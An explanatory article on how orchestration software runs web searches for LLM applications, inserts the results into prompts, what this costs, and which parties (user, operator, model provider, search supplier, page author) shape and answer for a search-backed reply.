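# How LLM applications insert web search results into prompts, and who is accountable for the answer

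## What is an orchestration layer, and who takes part in a search-backed answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each contain one. They can also answer questions about this morning's news, which no model can have learned in training, because other software searches the web and adds the results to the text that the model reads. A *search-backed answer* is one that a model writes after reading search results. The *orchestration layer* is the software around the model that prepares its input, runs the searches and determines what happens next.

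The user sees a single reply, but it may depend on one company's model, a second company's application, a third company's search index, and a web page written by someone with no connection to those companies. If the reply is wrong, deciding who is accountable requires knowing what each party contributed.

### What the model does and does not do

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) represents the model as *y* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the input text and *y* is the output. Because *f* is fixed while the model is answering, *retrieval*, which fetches text from an outside source such as a company's files or the web, can only change *x*.

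The whole of *x* is the *prompt*. It holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of any tools, and whatever the software has retrieved. Models process it in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. *Understanding and counting tokens*, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, puts a token at about three-quarters of an English word. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with in one call. According to *Context windows*, by Claude's maker Anthropic, the answer has to fit in it too, so a very long prompt leaves less room for the reply. In March 2026, Anthropic announced general availability of a million-token window, or roughly 750,000 words, for two models in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*.

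A model keeps no memory from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, an application must by default send the full conversation with every request. The guide's first example, a two-word greeting, takes 12 input tokens. The follow-up question takes 30, because the application sends the greeting and the model's reply over again along with it. The application may also write the model's "earlier replies" itself, and the guide's example does exactly that. What looks like memory is a transcript in the hands of the software. (Anthropic is testing an option under which its own servers hold the transcript for a few minutes. That moves the storage, but still not into the model.)

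The company that runs the application usually supplies one part of the prompt, called the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that apply from the first turn. Anthropic's guide gives an example for a multiple-choice quiz: "Answer with only the letter of the correct option."

A model also doesn't carry out actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that it "never runs anything on its own." The University of Cambridge's online tutorial *Tool use* illustrates this with multiplication. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, multiplied 1056 by 1316 and got an answer that was 4,240 too high. When the request also included a description of a multiplication function, the model produced the function's name and the two numbers, and three lines of ordinary code calculated the correct product. The function is a *tool*, the model's structured request for it is a *tool call*,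 and the product that the code sends back is the *tool result*. Web search works the same way, with a query in place of the two numbers.

### The jobs of the orchestration layer

In *What is LLM orchestration?*, Winland and Noble (2024) describe the orchestration layer as the backbone of an LLM application. They write for IBM, which sells orchestration software, and their broad list of the layer's tasks includes fact-checking the model's responses. A search-backed answer needs only five tasks: building the prompt, reading the output, running tools, carrying state forward, and stopping. A second example from the University of Cambridge tutorial implements all five in a few dozen lines of code.

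The user asks for the best pumpkin pie recipe. The code combines this seven-word question with a system prompt and descriptions of two tools, one that queries the search engine Brave and one that fetches the text of a web page. The developer wrote nearly all of the resulting 211-token prompt.

The model's first output is a tool call with the query "best pumpkin pie recipe" and contains no answer. Aalto University's course text *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* calls this point the execution boundary, where the application parses the request, checks it, and decides whether to run it. Here the code sends the query to Brave, keeps the top five results, and passes on only their titles and links.

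Next the code adds the tool call and its result to the conversation and calls the model again, since the second call would otherwise include nothing from the first. The model now replies with a list of five "highly-rated" recipes and an offer to say more. But the developer had chosen to discard everything except titles and links from the search results, so the model received no ratings or recipe text. Even in this toy example, both the model's wording and the developer's choice contributed to a small unsupported claim.

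In the simple case, the software ends the exchange when the model returns text without another tool call. But a model can keep calling the search tool indefinitely, so developers commonly limit the number of rounds.

### Fixed workflows and loops

Orchestration layers differ most in whether the code or the model picks the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes *workflows*, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from *agents*, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A shop's help desk might run as a workflow. For every question, the code searches the help pages, pastes the top three into the prompt and calls the model once. The model doesn't choose whether to search or what to search for. In an agent loop, the model reads the first results, asks for another search in different words,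 opens a page, and perhaps searches again before it answers.

Schluntz and Zhang say that workflows are predictable and consistent, while agents offer flexibility when nobody can foresee the number of steps. They also warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. They consider a single model call with retrieval enough for many applications. The choice also affects accountability, because the programmer of a workflow can say beforehand what kind of search will run and when, whereas the programmer of an agent can only set limits on its loop. *Delegation* adds another step between the search and the answer, since one model call may hand the searching to another and write the answer from what the second one reports.

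The loop can run on the application's computers or on those of the model's supplier. The application's code executes every call to a *client-side tool*, while the model's supplier executes calls to a *server-side tool* on its own systems, within a single request. In Anthropic's version, one request can trigger several searches before anything comes back, and the application takes no part in them. A developer who chooses a server-side tool hands part of the orchestration layer to the model's supplier.

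### How retrieval and tool use developed

The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. For a question *x*, a retriever scored each passage *z* by how closely its numerical representation matched the question's, and kept the best few. The model then read the question and a passage joined end to end, and the system weighed each possible answer *y* across the passages:

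*p*(*y* | *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The system gave more weight to passages that matched the question better. It followed a fixed workflow and retrieved passages for every question. In one standard test, it gave exactly the expected answer to 44.5% of the questions, against 34.5% for a much larger model that relied on its training alone. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the 2020 system was still right 11.8% of the time, so the text in the prompt did not fully determine its answers.

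In *WebGPT*, OpenAI's researchers (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) replaced the single lookup with browsing. They trained GPT-3 to issue text commands such as search, click, scroll and quote, which software carried out using Microsoft's Bing. Each step began with a fresh context, and the model's only record of earlier steps was a summary the software wrote. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using the question and the passages it had quoted. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

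WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations, but *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) produced a similar loop with a handful of worked examples in the prompt. Google's PaLM model wrote a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, then read the result and repeated the cycle, up to five or seven times depending on the task. Compared with reasoning alone, this method raised accuracy at checking factual claims from 56.3% to 60.9% but slightly lowered the score on multi-step questions, from 29.4% to 27.4%.

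Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted a model to learn for itself when a tool was worth calling. They had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those that satisfied

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

Here *L*⁺ is the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with the call but no result, and *τ* is a fixed threshold. A call was kept only if its result made the next words easier to predict. After further training on this text, the model wrote its own calls. At each one, the software paused the model, ran the tool, inserted the result and resumed generation.

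Commercial developers got the technique on 13 June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced models trained to return structured tool calls. A question about the weather in Boston, for instance, became a call to a weather function with the city filled in. Search has since become a standard product feature. When Claude gained it in March 2025, AiNews.com's *Anthropic Reportedly Using Brave Search to Power Claude’s Web Results* described Anthropic as catching up with ChatGPT and Perplexity. A developer can now switch on web search for Claude with one line in a request, as the first example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows.

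### The parties to one answer

Six parties can have a part in a search-backed answer. The table sets them out, with the pumpkin pie exchange as the example. (Statutes sort some of the same companies under labels of their own, such as provider and deployer.)

| Party | In the recipe example | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person asking | The question, any links supplied with it, and whether to check the sources |
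| Operator, who runs the application | The tutorial's author | The system prompt, the choice of tools, how much of each result reaches the model, the limits on the loop, and the display |
| Model provider | OpenAI | The model's training, and the search loop too if the tool is server-side |
| Search supplier | Brave | The index, the ranking and the extracts that come back |
| Author of the web page | The recipe sites | What the page says and whether it stays online |
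| Person the answer is about | The cook whom a later answer names as a recipe's author | Nothing in the process |

These shares can shift within one conversation. Later in the tutorial, the user pastes in a link and asks for a summary, so the user, rather than Brave, has picked the source. The search supplier's influence is easy to overlook. In the tutorial, two searches that differ only by a capital letter return different fifth results, an Allrecipes page in one and a Reddit discussion in the other. Whatever the reason for the difference, neither the developer nor OpenAI chose those results.

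Page authors have limited control over how answers use their pages. Google advises site owners to write clearly for human readers and to include headings and good images. An author who does all of this still cannot choose which question the page will help to answer, or which sentence the model will use. The person the answer is about is in a weaker position, because they may have no contract with any of the companies, cannot see the prompt, and may learn of the answer only when somebody repeats it.

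One company can fill several of these roles. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear at or near the top of its search results. According to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews*, an article in the advertising trade press, Google's Gemini models write them from web pages in Google's index. Google is therefore the operator, model provider and search supplier, and the only other participants are the user, the page authors and the people described.

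At the other extreme, a different firm fills each role. Most of the evidence for this comes from lists of *subprocessors*, the outside companies that handle customers' data on a firm's behalf. Superset's *Subprocessors*, dated March 2026, lists Anthropic for artificial intelligence and Tavily for web search. Harvey sells AI to lawyers, and its *Subprocessor List* names Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic as AI providers, so a user cannot tell from the product's name whose model wrote a given answer. These lists show which firms may be involved, but not which were involved on a particular occasion.

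An operator who switches on Claude's built-in search also takes on a search supplier it did not choose, because the model provider has suppliers of its own. When the feature appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wanted to know whose index it used, and found that Anthropic had just added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, reports checking this by asking Claude to search for pelican facts. Claude cited the same ten results that Brave gave for that query. A later copy of the list, kept by ConductAtlas, also includes a second company, TurboPuffer, under web search.

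## How does the system decide whether to search?

The orchestration layer runs a search when the operator, the user or the model instructs it to, and any of them can misjudge whether one is needed. A needless search adds delay and fees, and may add misleading text, when the model could have answered from its training. A missed search is harder to notice, because the user gets a fluent reply that may rest on facts a year or two out of date.

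### Who triggers the search

The simplest design searches on every request. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues worked this way, and OpenAI still offers a model for its Chat Completions interface that always searches the web before it replies. The operator decides once, by picking that model, and the system never skips a search it needs. But the operator also pays for unneeded searches, such as when the user types "thank you". Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, lists a price of $10 per 1,000 searches for Claude. The retrieved text costs extra because it counts as input in that turn and every later turn of the conversation. A sample response in the guide uses 6,039 input tokens to find the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon.

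A programmer can instead write a rule, such as searching whenever a question contains "latest" or "today". *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) uses a similar rule to analyze questions, not to trigger searches. It looks for the years 2024 to 2029, the word "November", and words such as "recent", "latest" and "current", and it matched 117 of 200 questions about fresh news and 1 of 200 about settled facts. Used as a trigger on these questions, it would have missed 83 that needed a search and caused one needless search. A classifier, a model that sorts questions before the main model answers them, can use more than keywords. One method of this general kind, Adaptive-RAG (Jeong and colleagues, 2024), adapts retrieval to the complexity of the question. With a rule or a classifier, the operator's code makes the decision, and a mistake is comparatively easy to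 investigate because anyone who has the code can rerun the same question.

Some applications let the user decide, through a button or a setting. Users often can't judge this well, since someone who doesn't know that a fact has changed has no reason to request a search. Unique's AI platform offers finer control as an option. It shows the proposed queries in a form, where the user can approve them, edit them, add others or decline the search. If the user doesn't respond within a time limit, 60 seconds by default, the software cancels the search.

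A developer can also force a search on particular requests. In OpenAI's newer Responses interface, search is optional when the "tool_choice" setting is "auto" and compulsory when it is "required" or specifies the search tool. Forcing a search suits a page that reports share prices, for example, where one missed search would be worse than many unnecessary ones. An organization's administrator can switch off Claude's web search, and a request that includes the tool then fails with an error instead of producing an answer from memory.

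Finally, the developer can offer the search tool and let the model decide whether to use it, which is the default in both the Responses interface and Claude's. Both kinds of mistake are then possible, and nobody can list them in advance. Responsibility is also more spread out, because the model provider trained the model, the operator wrote the instructions, and the user worded the question.

### How a model chooses

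The model generates either an answer or a search tool call based only on its training and its prompt, which includes the tool's name and description. It makes this choice through the same token-by-token process that writes the reply, and no separate component checks whether it knows the answer. The wording of the tool's description can therefore affect whether the model searches, and Anthropic includes work on tool descriptions among its principles for building tools.

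According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training data, or when the user asks it to. It answers without searching when the request concerns established facts, mathematics, creative writing or text already in the conversation. Operators can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less often.

One sentence in the system prompt can determine whether the model searches in a borderline case. For example, if a user asks who directs the Louvre and the system prompt restricts searching to requests for current information, the model may well answer from memory because the user never mentioned the date. If the system prompt instead tells the model to "err on the side of over-browsing", the model is much more likely to search.

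That second sentence comes from instructions that outsiders extracted from the system prompt of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when such instructions change. The researchers sent three OpenAI models 1,000 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally triggered a search. Each model ran with its own search instructions and with those of the other two.

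| Instructions taken from | Searches by GPT-5.3-chat | Searches by GPT-4.1-mini | Searches by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 407 | 478 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 145 | 417 | 640 |
| o4-mini | 169 | 440 | 634 |

*Number of the 1,000 messages on which each model searched.*

GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, which list when not to search, cut o4-mini's searches by a quarter but hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini's. The choice of model made a larger difference than the instructions. Under the most restrictive instructions, o4-mini still searched nearly three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat did under the most permissive. The experiment swapped whole blocks of instructions, so it can't show how much any single sentence contributed. The instructions are also reverse-engineered, and OpenAI has not confirmed them. Outsiders have little else to work with, since Anthropic was the only major lab publishing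 its chat products' system prompts as of April, according to Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. A user who gets a stale answer usually can't tell whether the model tends not to search or the operator discouraged it from searching.

The differences between companies are larger still. On the same 1,000 messages, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To test whether searching helped, Amani and colleagues took the messages on which each model had searched, reran them with search disabled, and had another model grade both sets of answers for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's average from 2.81 to 3.50, and Grok's and DeepSeek's by at least half a point. Claude's average fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29, although its answers became more complete.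 The grader's score was within one point of the human score on only 67% of a sample of 30 answers, so Claude's small drop is weak evidence that search made its answers less accurate. Still, the benefit of search does not appear to grow in proportion to how often a model searches.

### Needless and missed searches in five products

To tell which searches were mistakes, rather than just count them, someone has to know beforehand which questions need a search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan therefore built a set of 400 multiple-choice questions. Half asked about specific facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew. One of these asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half asked for settled knowledge, such as the name of the treaty that regulates the trade in conventional arms.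 Every question had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer".

Each of five commercial models answered every question twice, once without tools and once with the option to use its own vendor's search tool. Without tools, every model got at least 98.5% of the settled questions right, so searching on any of those questions was almost certainly unnecessary.

| Product | Searched needlessly (settled facts) | Failed to search (news) | Correct on news, search available |
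|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 8.5% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 10% | 83% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 80% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11% (unverified) | 36% (unverified) | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not measurable | not measurable | 59% |

Mistral Small was unusual in that it often declined to answer when it could have searched and probably found the answer. When it searched, it was right 38 times out of 39. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered incorrectly 20 times.

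Pathirage and Srijomkwan condense the news results into a Net Awareness Score:

NAS = (*aware* − *unaware*) / *number of questions*

A model counts as aware if it searches and then answers correctly, and as unaware if it doesn't search and either abstains or answers wrongly. With nine failed runs excluded, Mistral Small scores (38 − 110) / 191 = −0.38. Its published score is −0.51 because that score also penalizes correct answers whose stated reasons didn't satisfy a judge model. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast score 0.72 and 0.73. Treating an honest "not enough information" like a wrong answer is defensible as a measure of whether the model used its tool, but the two are very different for the person reading the answer. Mistral Small gave a wrong answer, with or without searching, on about 11% of the news questions, compared with 3.5% for GPT-5 mini.

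The figures for the last two products reflect the test software more than the models. The software recorded a search on every question for Gemini, whether or not Gemini had searched. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer after 79 of its 124 apparent searches, and in 31 of those cases the reason it gave mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, as if it had written its final answer without the search results.

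Even the two selective models were responding partly to wording. When a news question contained a cue such as a year or "recent", GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time and Grok 99%. Without a cue, those rates dropped to 82% and 77%, and Mistral Small's dropped from 34% to 2%. People don't put dates in most of their questions, so the rates in the table probably make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. *Look It Up* (2025) includes a set of questions that all require a search. The models tested searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of them, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate.

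The study's most useful finding may have come from a coding error. Every model was supposed to receive the same system prompt, which in the search condition included a sentence restricting searches to current information and obscure facts. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan audited their code, they found that it had sent different prompts to different vendors. GPT-5 mini received neither the system prompt nor the restriction. Grok 4 Fast received both, plus a stray instruction about extracting invoice data. The other three models received the prompts as intended.

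This undermines the most striking contrast in the table. Mistral Small, which searched on 20% of the news questions, was instructed to hold back, while GPT-5 mini, which searched on 92%, was not. Grok received the same instruction as Mistral Small and searched on 90%, which somewhat limits what the instruction can explain. But the swaps by Amani and colleagues showed that the same instruction can affect two models differently. These data therefore can't show how much of Mistral Small's low search rate is due to the model and how much to the instruction. They also can't show whether GPT-5 mini and Grok would still nearly tie under the same prompt. The vendors' search tools differed as well, so the comparison is at best between products as configured on the day. Ranking the models themselves requires a record of the prompts that actually reached them, and few published comparisons would be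 valid without one.

### Searching again, and when to stop

A model that can search once can usually search again. OpenAI distinguishes a quick lookup of a single fact from a question that needs several sources, for which it recommends a reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Longer research runs, which can take several minutes, form a third case. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, has names for all three:

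- **Web search without reasoning** passes the user's query straight to the search tool and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources. There is no planning.
- **Agentic search** lets a reasoning model search, analyze the results and decide whether to continue.
- **Deep research** extends this to many pages and produces a long report with citations.

OpenAI's own guide now has no separate mode called deep research. It recommends its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at a high reasoning setting.

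Agentic search and deep research both run as agent loops, in which the model can search again, open a page or look for a phrase within one. Amani and colleagues observed this in chat histories donated by 613 users. When the applications searched, Claude issued an average of 1.8 queries per message, DeepSeek 2.6, ChatGPT 3.1 and Grok 4.6. Claude sent its queries one at a time, while the others often sent several at once. Later queries tended to be more specific, with added dates, places or names. On ChatGPT and Claude, most of the new words came from earlier in the conversation and few came from pages the model had just retrieved. Only Grok drew much on its results. This doesn't prove that the other models ignored what they found, because a model might react to poor results by going back to the user's own words.

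Left to themselves, models tend to go on too long. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. ("How many eggs do tigers lay?" is one.) They raised the number of searches open to o4-mini from 0 to 19. The first search brought a large gain in accuracy on the answerable questions, and the gains ran out at about seven. Meanwhile the model became steadily worse at declining the unanswerable ones. To put a price on this, they defined the cost per correct response as

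TPC = Σ (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) / *number of correct responses*

where, for each question, *g* is the number of tokens the model generated, *x* the number it read, and *s* the number of searches. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct. The weights approximate commercial prices, with one search costing as much as 500 generated tokens. This cost rose with every increase in the limit.

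Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate of proper refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. Refusals may have fallen partly because people write down what they know far more often than what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. A model that finds nothing decisive may then take that as a reason to search more. When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that declining was a valid response, proper refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2% and the cost per correct response fell by a quarter, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. The models are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better when to stop.

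The orchestration layer can limit searches itself instead of relying on the model's judgment, most directly by capping their number. Anthropic says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more, so a cap that suits the first will be too low for the second. Failed searches count toward the cap, and a direct call beyond it returns an error. Unique's platform can have the model draw up a research plan, and by default cuts any plan down to five steps before running it. If someone asks for a comparison of seven companies and the plan has a step for each, the platform drops two companies before the first search.

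A separate limit applies to the provider's loop. When Claude reaches it, Anthropic returns the unfinished turn marked as paused, and the application must send it back for Claude to continue. An application that ignores the mark could show its user incomplete work as if it were finished.

Operators can also restrict which sources the model searches. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 permitted domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and they can limit a search to stored copies of pages instead of the live web. A medical application might permit only health agencies and journals, but the answer may be on a site outside that list. If a Claude search matches nothing, it returns an empty list and no error, and the model has to proceed without results from that search.

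Limits on time and cost are less visible. OpenAI caps how much text a search run can return unless the developer lifts the cap, and it limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens even for models that can read more. Its sample code for long research times out after 15 minutes. In tests by Xie and colleagues, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response and raised accuracy on answerable questions by half a percentage point. The operator chooses most of these settings and the provider fixes the rest. The user sees only the finished answer and may not be able to tell that a limit ended the search early.

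## How do search results get into the prompt?

In Anthropic's web search guide, a sample response giving the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon shows each step by which search results reach the prompt.

### One request from start to finish

The application sends Anthropic the user's question with a list of tools. The guide doesn't show the question, which was presumably something like "When was Claude Shannon born?" Developers who build their own tools have to describe each one and define its inputs. For Claude's built-in search, they need to supply only a type and a name, so Anthropic writes whatever description of the tool the model reads. Anthropic also adds its own system prompt to any request that includes a tool. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, this prompt takes 286 tokens on Claude Opus 5.5, and the developer pays for them.

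Claude first says it will search, then makes a tool call with the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's servers run the search and place the results directly after the call. The example shows a single result, Wikipedia's article on Shannon, with its address, title, last update date and content. Anthropic encrypts the content, so the developer sees only an unreadable string of characters.

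Claude then continues its response with the search result in its prompt. It writes that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The accompanying citation includes the article's URL, its title, and a quotation that is cut off mid-word because quotations are limited to 150 characters. The quotation contains the birth date but not the birthplace. Claude may have read about Petoskey further down the page, but the developer can't confirm that from the response.

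The search changed the prompt as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions on using tools | Anthropic | Present | Present |
| System prompt, if the application has one | Operator | Present | Present |
| Description of the search tool | Anthropic | Present | Present |
| Question about Shannon | User | Present | Present |
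| Announcement and query | Claude | Absent | Present |
| Title, address and text of the search result | Wikipedia's editors | Absent | Present |

Claude very likely learned Shannon's birthplace in training as well, so the answer may not come from the added text. A reader can't tell from the response which source it came from.

### What the answer costs

The example reports 6,039 input tokens, 931 output tokens and one search. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and each search cost one cent. The total is therefore

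6,039 × $0.000004 + 931 × $0.00002 + $0.01 ≈ $0.053

or a little over five cents. The guide doesn't name the model behind the example, so the table repeats the calculation for Anthropic's other current models. It assumes that each would use the same number of tokens, which is only roughly true.

| Model | Input | Output | Search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.06¢ | 0.05¢ | 1¢ | 1.1¢ |
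| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.2¢ | 0.9¢ | 1¢ | 3.1¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.4¢ | 1.9¢ | 1¢ | 5.3¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.8¢ | 3.7¢ | 1¢ | 9.6¢ |

The search fee makes up 90% of the cost on the cheapest model and about a tenth on the most expensive, where the operator mostly pays for the model's input and output tokens. OpenAI charges for search the same way, at one cent per call plus the price of the retrieved tokens.

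The token counts are probably illustrative. The visible response text would come to well under 200 tokens, not 931, although hidden reasoning could account for some of the difference. The guide also uses 6,039 as an output token count in another example. The input size is realistic, though. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, so 6,039 would cover the instructions and roughly two pages of text.

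Each follow-up question adds 2.4 cents on Opus 5.5, because the model processes those 6,039 tokens again. If they are still in Anthropic's cache, which temporarily stores text the model has already processed, that drops to about an eighth of a cent. Storing text in the cache costs 25% more than the ordinary input price for five minutes, or twice the ordinary price for an hour.

### Client-side and server-side tools

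In the Shannon example, Anthropic ran the search and built the next prompt, but with a client-side tool, the application's own code does both. Anthropic's example is a question about the weather in San Francisco. The first request contains the question and a description of a weather tool, and Claude responds with a tool call for "San Francisco, CA". The application then sends a second request with three messages containing the original question, Claude's tool call and the tool result. Claude answers that it is 15 degrees Celsius with partly cloudy skies.

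The weather result in this exchange, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", is a placeholder in the sample code, with a note to the developer to replace it with a real lookup. Claude had no way to distinguish it from a real result. An application that runs its own web searches can likewise control what the model reads by dropping, reordering, shortening or rewriting the results first. The message that carries the result also has the role "user", like the person's question, and only a marker inside the message identifies the text as a tool result.

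| | Client-side search | Server-side search |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the query | Application | Model provider |
| Who selects and shortens the results | Application | Model provider, within the operator's settings |
| Who adds the results to the prompt | Application | Model provider |
| Can the operator read the text the model received? | Yes | Usually not in full |
| Requests needed for one search | At least two | Usually one |

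Server-side search is less work for the developer, but it gives the operator less control over the text of the results. To continue the conversation, the application has to return Claude's earlier reply unchanged, including the encrypted content, which Anthropic's servers decrypt to restore the results to the prompt. If the application has removed or altered any of that content, the request fails. An operator who notices that one result is a hoax therefore can't simply edit its text and continue the conversation.

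Some applications use both kinds of tool, and a response can then contain a search query that hasn't run yet. Suppose Claude makes two calls at once, one to check a customer's order in the shop's database and one to search the web for a delivery strike. Anthropic hands control back to the application before running the search, so the response contains a query with no result after it. The search runs only after the application looks up the order and returns the result in a second request. Software that counts queries would record the search before it ran, even if the application never sent the second request and the search never ran at all.

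### What Anthropic and OpenAI show the developer

Both companies return more than the answer, but they reveal different parts of the search.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | In the tool call | Usually included, but not always |
| Pages found | Address, title and date of last update | Full list of addresses, if the developer requests it |
| Pages opened and searched within | Separate tool for fetching pages | Listed as actions, for reasoning models |
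| Text the model read | Encrypted | No documented field for page text |
| Citation | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the source | Address, title and location |

OpenAI labels each search call to show whether the model searched the web, opened a page or looked for text within a page. A developer can therefore see that the model opened a particular report and looked for a phrase in it. By default, the response lists only the pages that the answer cites, and OpenAI notes that the model often consults more pages than it cites. Developers have to request the full list of addresses, and the older Chat Completions interface can't supply it.

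OpenAI's list of sources can include live data feeds from other companies as well as web pages. These feeds appear under the labels "oai-sports", "oai-weather" and "oai-finance". A user who wants to check last night's score may find that the source is a feed with no page to read.

Anthropic's citations quote a little of the source, so a reader can begin checking a claim without opening the page, as with Shannon's birth date. Anthropic also splits the answer into blocks and attaches citations to the relevant ones, which shows which claim each citation is meant to support. OpenAI's Chat Completions citations show this by giving the positions of the first and last characters of the part of the answer that used the source, but they don't show which sentence on the page supports the claim. Neither company's citations guarantee that the source really supports the claim.

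Neither company's guide describes a field that names the search supplier or explains why one page ranked above another. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to its interface for agents, includes a recorded test from September 10, 2026. OpenAI told the agent to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red, and the agent answered that iron minerals in the soil rust, citing a NASA page. The guide prints the request and the answer but not the agent's search query or the text it retrieved. A reader can open the NASA page, but NASA may have changed it since the test.

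### How the content changes on the way

Several steps between the user's question and the text the model reads can remove, reorder or replace information. The first is writing the search query. Changing "When was Claude Shannon born?" to "claude shannon birth date" loses little, but a vague question can force the model to add something. Anthropic warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude might fill in "New York, NY". If that guess is wrong, the tool returns accurate information about the wrong city. For searches, the application can reduce this risk by supplying the user's approximate location. OpenAI cautions that a local search without a location may find nothing useful.

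The search supplier then ranks the pages, and software discards those below some cutoff. In the pumpkin pie example, the developer kept five results, so a better recipe in sixth place could not have affected the answer. With server-side search, the developer may not know the cutoff. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search context, but no setting guarantees a specific number of tokens or sources.

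A search result may contain only a preview of the page, such as its title and a short extract. A preview is often enough to find a birth date. But an extract about a medicine might give the adult dose and omit a warning about children that appears further down the page. The model can find the warning only if it opens the page, a separate step it may not take.

Opening a page doesn't guarantee that the model reads all of it, because the software may cut off a long one. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives typical sizes:

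- An average web page of 10 kilobytes takes about 2,500 tokens.
- A large page of technical documentation takes about 25,000.
- A research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000.

By that estimate, a single research paper would almost fill the 128,000 tokens that OpenAI allows for web search. Anthropic lets developers limit how much of a page its fetching tool returns and recommends doing so to avoid unexpected costs, though the omitted text might contain the answer.

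Summarizing carries a different risk because it replaces the source's words with new ones. An application can use one model call to condense each page and another to write the answer from the summaries. If the first call shortens "preliminary results suggest" to "results show", the second call cannot recover the lost uncertainty. The final answer can then be faithful to its prompt but still misrepresent the page.

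The newest of these steps is filtering by code that the model writes. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) introduced this in February. Basic search puts every result into the prompt, including much that is irrelevant to the question. With dynamic filtering, Claude writes a short program that runs the search and picks out the relevant parts, and only the program's output reaches the prompt. Newer versions of the search tool do this by default. The Shannon example uses basic search.

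Anthropic tested the method on two sets of hard search tasks. BrowseComp asks for one fact that is deliberately difficult to find. DeepsearchQA asks for every correct answer to a question that has many, and scores the results with

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

where *p* is the share of the model's answers that are correct and *r* is the share of the correct answers that the model found. A model that lists everything it comes across gets a high *r* but a low *p*, and so a poor score.

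| Model | BrowseComp accuracy, basic search | BrowseComp accuracy, with filtering | DeepsearchQA F1, basic search | DeepsearchQA F1, with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 69.8% | 77.3% |

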